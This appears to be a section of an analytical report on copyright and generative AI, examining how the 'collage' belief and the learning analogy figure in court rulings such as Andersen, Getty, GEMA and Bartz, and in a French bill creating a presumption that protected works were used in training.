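Backward inference, from a model's output to its training data, fails for combinations of familiar elements that the model can recombine well. A picture of a green teapot on a beach is evidence that a similar picture was in the training data only if the model would otherwise have been less likely to produce it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the training data included such a picture. If the model succeeds on 95 per cent of requests when it has seen the combination and 90 per cent when it has not, a successful picture raises that estimate only to 51 per cent. If it succeeds on only 10 per cent of requests for unseen combinations, the estimate rises to 90 per cent.

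The strength of the inference therefore depends on the model and the type of combination. It is weak for colours and single objects, and stronger for arrangements that are hard for models to recombine, such as the angles in Jeong and colleagues' experiment. It will weaken as models improve.

It is usually much safer to infer that the individual elements of an output were in the training data. A model that draws recognisable teapots was almost certainly trained on pictures of teapots, since even the simple models in these experiments needed examples of a colour or shape before they could use it. But the user may have supplied the element in a picture, and Wang, Gupta and colleagues found that their method sometimes produced what looked like new elements by blending ones the model had learned. Even when the inference is sound, it usually shows only that the training data included a type of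 picture, not a particular photographer's work.

Extraction tests have shown that some outputs are copies, which recombination does not explain. The useful evidence is the number of specific details in an output that the request did not mention. A request for an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora explains the whip and the fedora, but not a close likeness to Indiana Jones. A model could produce one or two such details by chance or from general patterns, but it is very unlikely to produce all of them without having learned from pictures of the character, which could be posters, fan art or film stills.

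## Copyright lawsuits: the collage claim and the learning analogy in court

In several early copyright lawsuits, the claimants' case depended on how a generative model produces its output, and their lawyers pleaded the copying belief as fact. Judges had to decide the legal consequences of that claim, often before either side had produced evidence. The learning analogy also came up in court, and one judge relied on it heavily.

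### The collage claim against Stable Diffusion

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion. They also sued Midjourney and the online art community DeviantArt, whose image generator relied on Stable Diffusion. According to The Art Newspaper (2023), the artists called Stable Diffusion "merely a complex collage tool". They said Midjourney could only remix and reassemble other people's copyrighted work.

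Judge William Orrick quoted the artists' complaint in his first ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023). The artists also claimed that a trained model could produce a copy of any of its training images, which made it similar to a folder of billions of picture files, but more compressed. Yet they conceded that an output was generally unlikely to closely match any particular training image, because the system blended several stored images into a hybrid.

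The collage version let the artists hold both positions. If every output blends stored copies, every output copies something, even when it looks like nothing in the training data. The artists concluded that every output was a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. Making one normally requires the copyright owner's permission, so on this theory almost every picture made with Stable Diffusion would infringe.

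The companies replied that nobody could compress five billion images into a working program. They also argued that the artists themselves had described diffusion as using equations to capture concepts from images, and that this is not copying.

On 30 October 2023 Judge Orrick ruled on motions to dismiss, dismissing most of the claims and giving the artists permission to amend them. In ruling on such a motion, a judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations if they are plausible and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

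The artists argued that they did not have to show that the outputs resembled their work. They relied on a case about copyrighted songs played live and from a compact disc, where the copying was obvious. Judge Orrick thought their case was different because he found it implausible that every training image was copyrighted, or that every output relied on copyrighted images. He also doubted that a derivative-work claim could succeed without some similarity to the original.

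One of the precedents he cited concerned real collages. An advertiser had combined a photographer's pictures with other images, and the court treated the advertisements as derivative works because the photographs, though altered, were still recognisable. Even if the collage claim described image generators correctly, it was weak in law because the test is whether protected material is recognisable in the result, and the artists had conceded that close matches were unlikely.

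The surviving claim was mainly about training. Andersen alleged that Stability had downloaded billions of images, including hers, to build the model. Downloading an image copies it, regardless of how the finished model works. Stability disputed the facts but accepted that the judge could not yet resolve them. McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims ended at this point because they had not registered their works.

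Andersen could show that Stability had used her pictures without backward inference, because LAION's list of training images is public and she had searched for her name on a website that indexes it. Judge Orrick accepted the search results as enough for the claim to proceed. A claimant cannot run such a search when the defendant keeps its training data secret, and a French proposal for a presumption of use is meant to address this difficulty.

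### The compressed-copies theory

Judge Orrick told the artists to define "compressed copies" if they wanted to keep using the phrase. He also suggested a more careful version of the theory, in which the model contains mathematical instructions that can reconstruct training images in whole or in part. This version is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation, and much easier to defend than the claim that the model stores billions of pictures.

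Ten artists filed the amended complaint, which added Runway AI as a defendant. They cited research in which image generators had reproduced some of their training images. They also quoted Stability's chief executive, who had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them.

On 12 August 2024, Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the new theory to proceed in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. The artists argued that the model was itself an infringing copy, and that anyone who distributed it was distributing their works. Judge Orrick noted that both arguments depended on whether the model contained the works in some manner. He did not think it mattered at this stage that the works might exist only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He left the evidence to summary judgment,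 when a judge decides whether the facts the parties have gathered justify a trial.

The chief executive's remark is poor evidence of what the model contains. Extraction tests recovered so few of Stable Diffusion's training images that the model cannot recreate every one on request. But the judge could reasonably treat the remark as an admission by someone who should know. It also shows that a company, while promoting its own product, can spread the belief that models store copies of their training images.

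The extraction research is better evidence, but only for the images the researchers recovered. The artists would probably need to extract some of their own work from the model to prove that it copies them.

The artists did offer a form of backward inference by entering their own names as prompts and exhibiting pictures that resembled their art. Midjourney objected that these could just as easily have come from works the artists had not registered, or from elements that copyright does not protect. Judge Orrick treated the pictures as support for the claim's plausibility, not as proof of infringement. That seems right, since a picture in an artist's style shows that the model has learned something about the artist but not that it contains a particular painting.

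The copying belief is most visible in Judge Orrick's ruling on whether Stability had induced its users to infringe. The artists alleged that the product's operation "necessarily invokes copies or protected elements" of existing works. Orrick found it plausible that Stable Diffusion created infringement when people used it and that Stability had designed it to do so. Stability called any reproduction a glitch, and he left that dispute for later. If the artists cannot prove that ordinary use involves copying, this part of their case becomes much weaker.

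The artists lost another claim because of their concession about outputs. US law forbids removing information such as a signature or an owner's name from a work in order to conceal infringement, and the artists alleged that training did this. Judge Orrick followed decisions that apply the rule only to identical copies, while acknowledging that the point was unsettled. He dismissed the claim permanently because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works.

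### The claim that every output of Llama infringes

Three weeks after Judge Orrick's first ruling, another judge in the same court rejected a similar theory about text. The novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and the author Christopher Golden had sued Meta over its Llama language models. They claimed that every output was a derivative work, and that the models were too, because they could not function without the expressive information Meta had extracted from books.

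Judge Vince Chhabria called the claim about the models nonsensical because a language model could not be understood as an adaptation of a novel. He dismissed the claim about outputs because the authors had not described any output, let alone one that resembled their books. They had to show that an output was similar even though Meta had copied the books in full for training. Meta had not asked him to dismiss the separate claim about training copies, so the case continued on that claim.

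Later extraction studies support Judge Chhabria on the outputs but complicate his statement about the models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost nothing of Kadrey's own *Sandman Slim*, but it could regenerate almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, so calling the model a copy of that book is not nonsensical.

### Why courts in London and Munich disagreed about storage

In November 2025, two European courts reached apparently opposite conclusions on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. On 4 November, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim over Stable Diffusion. On 11 November, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics.

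Getty, which licenses photographs, had begun with a much broader case. According to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

Getty's remaining argument was based on imports. Under UK law, someone can infringe copyright by importing an "infringing copy" of a work. An imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed. Getty reasoned that Stability made the weights through training, which requires copying the photographs, so making them in the UK would have infringed. Getty therefore argued that the weights were an infringing copy even if they contained no photographs.

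Getty's lawyers therefore told Mrs Justice Joanna Smith that they were not alleging that Stable Diffusion stored any of Getty's works. She accepted the unchallenged evidence of an expert witness, Professor Brox, that the model could not store all its training images because its weights take up far less space than the images do.

The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion could produce nearly identical versions of training images, and that a network can memorise some items while learning general patterns from the rest. But Getty had offered no evidence that the model had memorised any of its photographs.

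The judge's central finding was that by the end of training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", and that its weights are the product of patterns and features that they "have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). She therefore held that the weights were not an infringing copy, even though someone had copied the photographs while making the model.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with marks resembling Getty's watermarks. Models learn patterns that repeat across a very large number of pictures, as a watermark does, though someone with the collage belief might see the generated mark as a piece of a stored photograph. The mark is good evidence that watermarked pictures were in the training data, but it does not identify any particular one.

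The Munich claimant, GEMA, collects royalties for songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), it sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which ChatGPT had repeated largely word for word in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and only reflected patterns from their training data as a whole. *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), by the Swiss collecting society SUISA, reports that OpenAI accepted that unintended repetition could occur but said that the output depended on what the user typed.

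The court did not accept that patterns and copies are mutually exclusive. The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters; it was enough that the model could produce something recognisable as the lyrics. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, the court located the copy in the models themselves, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

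The court's backward inference was sound. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage stating that the tokens in the memorised lyrics often had probabilities close to 100 per cent. If each token had a probability of 99 per cent, the model would produce 50 correct tokens in a row about 60 per cent of the time. A match that long cannot come from a simple request that does not contain the lyrics.

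| | Getty Images v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Works in dispute | Millions of photographs | Lyrics by nine songwriters |
| Evidence that the model memorised them | None | Long passages in ChatGPT's replies |
| What the claimant argued | The way Stability made the model was enough | The models had memorised the lyrics |
| What the court found about storage | The weights store no Getty works | The weights contain the lyrics |
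| Result on copyright | Claim failed | Claim largely succeeded |

The courts reached different results mostly because they had different evidence. The Munich court found that specific works were in the weights, whereas Getty never asked the London court to find this. Both judgments are compatible with the extraction studies, which recovered some works almost whole but no part of most others. The London judgment would be wrong if read as a general claim that Stable Diffusion stores no training images, but it was right about Getty's images on the evidence before the judge.

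The law differed too. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part, and the Munich court applied that right to the weights. The court also considered an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the exception covered copies OpenAI made while assembling the training material, but not the training itself. Smit reads the decision as allowing training too, provided that no permanent copies remain in the model. On either reading, the exception did not protect the memorised lyrics.

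The objection that nobody can read a lyric in a model's weights is the same argument that piano-roll manufacturers once made. Smit recalls that in 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of a song, because people could not read the music from its perforations. In the same year, countries that had signed the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gave composers rights over mechanical reproduction. The objection would succeed only if copyright required a court to find exactly where a work is stored, and Smit points out that this requirement would reward developers for building models that nobody can interpret.

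### Appeals and the EU Court of Justice

On 16 December 2025, the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal on its copyright claim (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She described the meaning of "infringing copy" as a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, listed Getty's appeal as pending in May 2026.

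The appeal concerns the meaning of a statute, so it could change the result without changing the judge's findings about storage. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading, a model could be an infringing copy of every work its developer copied for training, including works it cannot reproduce. Someone who holds the copying belief might see that as confirmation, but the ruling would rest on how Stability made the model, not on what the model contains.

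The Munich decision came from a first-instance court, so it does not settle the question for Germany or the EU. Smit argues that a final answer on copies inside models must come from the EU Court of Justice, and identifies *Like Company v. Google Ireland* as the case to watch. A Hungarian court referred it in April 2025, and it was still pending when Smit's article appeared in March 2026.

### The learning analogy in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

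The learning analogy has had its greatest influence on fair use, a defence for which US judges weigh four factors. Two of these dominated the first rulings on language models. One is the purpose of the copying, which favours the defendant if it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work. The other is the effect on the market for the original.

Andrea Bartz and other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, for training on their books. According to Smit, their own lawyer introduced the comparison with human learning. The lawyer argued that using books to train Claude was like using them to teach a person to read and write, so authors should be able to stop Anthropic from using their books that way.

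Judge William Alsup used the comparison against the authors on 23 June 2025. He reasoned that authors cannot charge people each time they read a book, remember it or draw on it to write something new. He compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and considered the training highly transformative. The authors had also complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup saw no difference between this and complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and he held that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

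Judge Alsup used the learning analogy without rejecting the belief that models contain copies. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models kept compressed copies of their books. He still found the training to be fair use, noting that the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached Claude's users.

The learning analogy leaves out copying, which matters legally. A developer copies every work to train on it, whereas a person normally reads a book without copying it. In Getty's case, Stability confirmed that it had stored the images on Amazon's servers and made temporary copies in the memory of its graphics processors. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, makes this objection in *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd*. It is right that training involves copying on a scale that human learning does not, but that shows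 only that a developer needs a defence such as fair use. A court must still decide whether the developer has one.

Anthropic won only part of the case. It had also downloaded about seven million pirated books for a permanent library, and Judge Alsup held that fair use did not excuse those copies. Comparing training with reading did not help Anthropic on this point, since a person who learns from stolen books has still taken them unlawfully. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

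Politicians use the analogy too. In July 2025 President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their systems read, and compared this with a person reading an article and learning from it. He added that AI is not allowed to copy or plagiarise an article. The analogy tends to blur this distinction between learning and copying.

### Judge Chhabria's rejection of the analogy

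Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Chhabria decided the remaining fair-use question in the authors' case against Meta. He called Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy", reasoning that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

Judge Chhabria's main concern was market dilution, in which a mass of new works reduces demand for existing ones without copying any of them. For example, a publisher might use a model to produce thousands of cheap romance novels, and human novelists might sell fewer books as a result, even if none of the new novels resembled theirs. He thought this kind of harm would often defeat a fair-use defence, whereas Judge Alsup had treated it as ordinary competition.

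Meta nevertheless won, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed their market. Judge Chhabria also agreed that training was transformative, though he rejected the comparison with human learning that the other judge had used to reach that conclusion.

They also disagreed on piracy. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) notes that the way Meta obtained the books did not decide the case for Judge Chhabria, whereas the pirated copies led to Anthropic's settlement. That dispute is about how a company acquired books, not how a model learns.

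AI Central's *A Contradictory Ruling on Copyright* argues that much of the *Kadrey* ruling is dicta, meaning remarks the judge did not need to make to decide the case, and predicts that *Bartz* will prove more influential. The dicta label is fair for the market dilution theory, since Meta would have won on the evidence either way, but later judges may still consider the theory. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) notes that neither decision rules out other claims based on harm to the market for a work.

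### Do metaphors decide these cases?

Smit examines disputes over training, memorisation and the ownership of AI output, and concludes that conflicting decisions are best explained by whether the judge accepts the dominant metaphor. Under that metaphor, a model learns and memorises as a person does, so copyright should not interfere with its training and the model contains no copies.

Smit gives good examples of lawyers slipping between the human and technical meanings of a word. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz wrote that image models know what a stormtrooper from *Star Wars* looks like, and doubted that this amounted to storage. He also argued that authors have no exclusive right over memorisation, since otherwise someone could be taken to court for memorising a poem. That argument works only if a model's memorisation is like a person's. Smit replies that a person who reads *Harry Potter*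 does not end up with a fixed set of numbers from which others can regenerate the book.

Smit's criticism of Judge Alsup is less convincing. Smit reduces the ruling to the argument that copyright does not restrict learning, training is learning, and so copyright does not restrict training. He considers the conclusion invalid because the second step is a metaphor. But an argument by analogy needs two things to be alike only in the respects that matter. Smit concedes in a footnote that Judge Alsup may have meant this, and complains that the judge did not explain it. This is a fair objection to the opinion, but it does not show that the metaphor produced the result.

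The same metaphor also supports opposite conclusions, so accepting it does not determine which side wins. The authors' lawyer in *Bartz* used it to argue that training required permission. In *Kadrey*, a group of copyright professors supporting the authors argued that people always learn from the works they read, and that this has never been enough to make copying fair use. If training is the same as human learning, they reasoned, it has no new purpose and is not transformative.

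A better test is whether each ruling would stand without the copying belief or the learning analogy. For each of them, the table shows the result of this test, what the rule assumes and what reasons the judge gave.

| Ruling | What the rule assumes about models | Main reasons given | Would the result stand without either belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Andersen*, 2023 | Nothing | No clear account of stored copies, and no similar outputs | Yes |
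| *Andersen*, 2024 | A model may contain works in mathematical form | The chief executive's remark, research papers and outputs made with artists' names | Yes for the training claims; the others need proof of copying |
| *Kadrey*, 2023 | Nothing | No similar outputs | Yes |
| *Getty*, 2025 | A model need not store what its developer trained it on | Expert evidence and Getty's concession | Yes |
| *GEMA*, 2025 | A work can exist as probabilities | The models could reproduce the lyrics | Yes |
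| *Bartz*, 2025 | Training resembles reading in the ways that matter | Comparisons with readers, writers and schoolchildren | Probably on purpose, less clearly on market harm |
| *Kadrey*, 2025 | Training differs from teaching a person | The scale of possible competition, and weak evidence of harm | Yes |

Only *Bartz* relies heavily on a metaphor, mainly in its analysis of market harm. Judge Alsup could have reached the same result without comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren, by holding that copyright protects expression and that a competing book that takes none of it causes no relevant harm. He came close when he wrote that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. However, that holding would not have answered Judge Chhabria's point about scale. The classroom comparison makes that point easy to overlook, so it probably influenced his reasoning on market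 harm.

The scale argument does not depend on rejecting the learning analogy. Even if a model learned exactly as a child does, it would differ from a child in that a company could run a million copies of it at once. Judge Chhabria could have accepted that the model learns and still worried about market dilution.

Metaphors explain even less about the two European rulings. Mrs Justice Smith found the parties' analogies too controversial to be of real assistance and put them aside. She wrote that the weights had "learnt" patterns, but the result would have been the same if she had written that training adjusted the weights. Smit himself attributes the *Getty* decision to Getty's concessions and the location of the training. The Munich court used the word memorisation throughout and found copying anyway.

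Smit's strongest example may be the dispute over who owns AI output, where Chinese and American authorities both require human creativity. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court compared an image generator to a camera and held that the person who wrote the prompts owned the picture. The US Copyright Office has refused to register pictures made with Midjourney, partly because users cannot predict what it will produce. But the two metaphors, a tool and an independent creator, reflect a real disagreement about how much control the user has. The facts also differed. In one American case the applicant said he had used 624 prompts but refused to show them.

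Murray similarly argues, in *AI Pirated my Art and Birthed Infringing Works*, that metaphors favouring the other side, such as "collaging" and "theft", have confused the questions of infringement and fair use. The *Andersen* rulings give this some support, because Judge Orrick had to ask the artists what they meant before he could assess their claim. But he did ask, and the collage claim did not survive in its original form.

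Both scholars rely on reading arguments and opinions, which cannot show how a judge would have ruled if the technology had been described differently. An experiment could ask two groups of practising lawyers to decide the same case. One group's file would say that a model "learns" and "memorises", and the other's that a developer "adjusts weights" and "encodes text". If Smit is right, the two groups should decide differently even when both files include accurate expert evidence.

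### What pleadings and rulings can show about belief

Lawyers write complaints to win, so a complaint is weak evidence of what they believe. "Collage tool" is a vivid accusation that a judge, a journalist or a future juror can understand at once, and mock jurors judge AI-assisted work more harshly than human work. The lawyers may have believed the description, or they may have chosen it because it would support a claim over every output. OpenAI likewise had an obvious interest in telling the US Copyright Office that its models are like a person who has read a book and set it down.

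Parties also decide which facts a judge will consider. Getty could have tried to show that Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs, but it chose a legal argument that did not require this. When the judge later dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, she insisted that the order record how the dismissal came about, so that nobody could say the court had decided them. People who cite *Getty* as proof that AI models contain no copies overlook how Getty's choices narrowed the case.

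Settlements further reduce the evidence. Smit explains that the *Bartz* authors had little financial reason to sue over copies inside Claude, because US law awards a fixed range of damages for each infringed work, however many times the defendant copied it. The pirated library was already enough to claim those damages. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore provides no evidence about whether Claude memorised their books. It also made an appeal court less likely to review Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren.

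The remaining rulings come from first-instance judges, who had different evidence and in some cases had to accept a claimant's description of the technology. The rulings are better evidence of which theories can survive legal scrutiny than of what judges believe. A judge who writes that a model "learns" may believe it, may be writing from habit or may be repeating the experts' word, and the opinion seldom makes clear which.

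## Copyright bills and regulatory drafts: disclosure rules and presumptions of use

Sarah Andersen could show that Stability AI had used her pictures because the list of training images was public. Most authors have no such list to search. Legislators have proposed requiring developers to disclose what they trained on, or having courts presume that a developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise. The French Senate has passed a bill that would create such a presumption. Its sponsors defended it partly by backward inference, so it is a good case for asking whether a folk theory influenced a copyright rule.

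### The French bill

Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues, from the right, centre and left, introduced the bill on 12 December 2025. They had spent part of that year on an inquiry into AI and the arts. Government-led talks between rights holders and AI companies had ended in November without agreement on payment. The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026.

The single article of the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would apply to civil disputes. A claimant would have to produce one indication (*indice*) that makes it plausible that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work. The court would then presume this use unless the provider proved otherwise. The indication could concern the system's development, deployment or output. The rule would also apply to cases already in progress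 when it takes effect.

Before the vote, the Senate's president asked for an opinion from the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court and the state's adviser on draft laws. The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) found no constitutional obstacle and stressed that the presumption covers use, not infringement. If a novelist showed that a chatbot recites two pages of her book, the court would presume that the developer had used the book, but the developer could still rely on the EU exception for text and data mining. That defence might succeed if the developer had obtained the book lawfully and the novelist had not reserved her rights.

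The bill has since stalled in the National Assembly. ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* (2026) reports that the presidents of the Assembly's political groups left it off the agenda for a cross-party week in June. The culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June so that it could become law without returning to the Senate. The Socialist group then put it on the agenda for 19 November, but the deputies ran out of time before reaching it, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

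### From an output to the training data

In the explanatory memorandum to *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels*, the sponsors, Darcos, Evren and colleagues (2025), justify treating outputs as evidence by appealing to what happens most often. They consider it plausible that a system used an author's works when it produces something in that author's style, repeats extracts from a work, analyses it or generates something that resembles it.

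These outputs differ greatly as evidence, as the table illustrates with invented numbers. For each kind of output, it lists an assumed chance that one attempt will produce it if the claimant's work was in the training data, and another if the work was not. The last three columns show the resulting probability that the work was in the training data, for someone who started with an estimate of 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

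| Output (illustrative numbers) | Chance if the work was in the data | Chance if it was not | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long exact passage | 1% | 0.001% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Famous character | 90% | 60% | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| General style | 50% | 45% | 11% | 53% | 91% |

The middle figure for the character is 60 per cent. The starting estimate that the work was in the data is 0.5, and the chance of the output is 0.9 if the work was in the data and 0.6 if it was not. Multiplying the starting estimate by each chance gives 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9) and 0.30 (0.5 × 0.6). The probability that the work was in the data, given the output, is 0.45 divided by the total of 0.75, or 60 per cent.

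The long passage is almost conclusive evidence of use whatever the starting estimate, even though the model rarely produces it. A famous character is much weaker evidence, because a model could learn the character from posters, reviews or fan art without the claimant's film or novel. Style is weaker still, since other artists work in similar styles and models can combine features they learned separately. The assumed 0.001 per cent would be far too low for a famous quotation, which a model can learn from other people's books.

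The probability that a developer used a work depends more on the starting estimate than on a match in style. A developer that copied most of the public web probably copied a picture that had been online for ten years, so a presumption of use would usually be right. This is the best argument for the senators' reasoning, and it fits their remark about what happens most often, but it hardly depends on the resemblance. For an obscure work that was never online, a match in style would leave the probability near 11 per cent, yet a court that followed the memorandum could still presume use.

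Claimants can also try many prompts and show only the best results. With the numbers above, ten independent attempts are more than 99.7 per cent likely to produce at least one match in style whether or not the work was in the data, so such a match is almost no evidence that it was. The exact passage is still strong evidence after 100 attempts, when the chance of getting it at least once is 63 per cent if the work was in the data and 0.1 per cent if it was not. Courts would do well to ask how many attempts a claimant made.

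*Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026) records that Jean Bodart, a deputy who supported the bill, objected in committee that a model can acquire a style indirectly, without absorbing the author's own works. He also thought the definition of an indication too broad. Emmanuel Maurel, the deputy who steered the bill through the committee, nevertheless listed style as a possible trigger, giving the example of the pictures imitating the Japanese animation studio Ghibli that spread online in March 2025. He also listed better evidence, such as proof that a developer had used a pirate library or that its model had memorised a work.

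### Why the threshold is low

The main argument for the bill is that only the developer knows what it trained on. European law already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. However, Maurel notes that the official template asks them to list only the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of material taken. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist whose work appeared on a minor website would probably not find that site on the list. Maurel would prefer full disclosure but thinks only the EU can require it, and describes the presumption as a second-best solution.

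The sponsors also needed a fact that an author could prove without access to the developer's records, and an output qualifies because anyone can generate one. When Senator Monique de Marco proposed dropping the requirement for an indication, Darcos replied that this would unbalance the bill and might make it unconstitutional. Resemblance therefore has a legal function in the bill apart from its value as evidence.

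In the Assembly, *Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed raising the threshold for the presumption to several serious and consistent indications. Maurel objected that this would make creators prove what the presumption was meant to help them establish, and the committee rejected the amendment. Some supporters seem to have thought that the bill required more evidence than it does. In the Senate, Jérémy Bacchi defended a presumption based on a body of serious indications, including stylistic resemblance and repeated content, whereas the Conseil d'Etat had confirmed that one indication could be enough.

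The number of indications is probably the wrong thing to regulate. One long passage reproduced exactly is far better evidence than a dozen similarities of style, but a rule that counted indications could favour the similarities. A better amendment would have kept one indication as sufficient and excluded style. Judges could exclude style without an amendment, because the bill leaves them to decide what is plausible, but the memorandum and both chambers' committee reports would encourage them to accept it as an indication.

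The bill is also meant to make AI companies negotiate. Darcos and colleagues write that the rule should encourage a market in licences without any trial. The Sénat's *Compte rendu abrégé officiel* (2026), a summary record of the debate, shows that the sponsors thought this was already happening. Darcos pointed out that the head of the French developer Mistral AI had proposed that AI companies pay a revenue-based contribution. Laurent Lafon, who chairs the culture committee, told ministers that dialogue with large AI companies was possible only under threat of legislation. Such a threat could work even if every senator understood the technology.

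### Proving that a work was not used

Opponents argue that no developer could rebut the presumption. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told the Senate that a company would have to analyse tens of terabytes of data to prove a negative, which she called simply impossible. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni makes a similar objection and predicts "copyright trolling", in which people sue mainly to extract settlements. The Senate committee's summary, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), replies that companies whose business is processing data on a massive scale can hardly claim that this is too difficult. Béatrice Piron, a deputy who supported the bill, thought a register of training data would be enough.

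Rudoni's version of the objection contains a misconception of its own. He writes that a developer could not establish that a work was absent from "billions of parameters", which is another name for the weights. But the developer would search its records of the training data, which are ordinary files of text and images, and would not have to search the weights. The phrase may only be loose wording, but it implies that the weights are a store where someone might look for a book.

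If a developer has kept its training data, searching it for a known text is routine, even across tens of terabytes, so calling the search "simply impossible" is an exaggeration for exact copies. Finding a translation, a cropped picture or a long quotation in someone else's article is harder, and the bill does not make clear whether these would count as "use".

The objection is strongest for models that already exist. A company that deleted its training data, or bought part of it from a supplier, may have nothing to search. Starting a register now would not help the company, and the presumption would apply to pending cases. The committee refused Prisca Thevenot's request for a six-month delay to let providers prepare. The delay would have helped with new models but could not have restored lost records.

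Companies that build products on someone else's model never held the training data. The Conseil d'Etat expects them to bring the model's developer into the case, which could relieve them of all liability. A small French company might still find this expensive when the developer is in California. A deputy tried to limit the rule to model developers, but the attempt failed in committee.

Even a complete search might not convince a court. Bodart warned that a developer could hand over a partial or edited dataset and that the judge could not check it. The Conseil d'Etat suggests an expert examination that respects trade secrets. Rudoni asks why the law also needs a presumption if the claimant could request that examination and the expert could find the answer. The presumption would still matter when the expert found no usable records, because the developer would then lose instead of the author.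 Putting that risk on the developer, which could have kept records, seems fair for future models and harsher for past ones.

### What French legislators said about how models work

Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist, gave the plainest statement of the belief that generative models look up their answers, in an exchange with Anne Genetet in the Assembly committee in June 2026. Genetet, who had reservations about the bill, said that AI "learns all by itself". She cited an American company's announcement that its system had solved a mathematical problem by its own reasoning, without plundering anything, and added that someone could teach a system music theory. Delaporte called this a fantasy. He said that a system's answers rest on probabilities and on matching things together, and that it will "necessarily" query databases to answer a question.

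Each of them was partly right. The mathematical system had learned from a large body of earlier work, as Delaporte said, but it could not have retrieved from a database a proof that nobody had written. Delaporte would have been right about a chatbot that searches the web before replying. Genetet's version of the learning analogy left out the copying that developers do to train a model. Copyright does not protect theorems, so the example has little bearing on novels or songs.

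Their exchange is not evidence that the copying belief produced the bill, because Delaporte was answering an opponent in a debate two months after the Senate had adopted the text. He also gave other reasons for supporting the bill, including fair payment for authors and the negotiations it had already prompted.

The senators' own metaphors mostly concern taking. Agnès Evren, one of the sponsors, called the bill an "anti-pillage" law and described works as fuel for AI, an image that does not imply that the works reappear in the output. Pierre Ouzoulias quoted an ancient Roman law against luring away a neighbour's harvest by magic. He also rejected the idea that a work loses its protection when a company dilutes it in an anonymous mass of data, a very different image from stored works pasted together. These metaphors fit how training actually works, and they express a moral judgement about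 copying works for it without permission.

In the memorandum, Darcos and colleagues also describe outputs as "lookalikes" of works rather than as collages. They write that a company can produce these lookalikes cheaply and in large numbers, and that they may replace human creations. Judge Chhabria raised the same concern about market dilution in the lawsuit against Meta, and it applies even to outputs that copy nothing.

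The bill rests on the correct premise that an output can be evidence about training. Its text does not assume that models look up or assemble works. One phrase in the original version was more ambiguous, because it presumed that the AI system had exploited the work, which could suggest that the system drew on it while running. The Senate changed this to use by the provider, on the advice of the Conseil d'Etat, which wanted to make clear who would be liable.

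The sponsors' stated reasons include the weakest form of backward inference, which is inference from style. But the idea of a presumption came from a 2025 report by two professors for an official advisory council on copyright, and developers' secrecy would justify some presumption whatever legislators believed about outputs. The inference probably influenced the list of acceptable indications more than the decision to create a presumption. Removing style and general resemblance from that list would strengthen the case for the rest.

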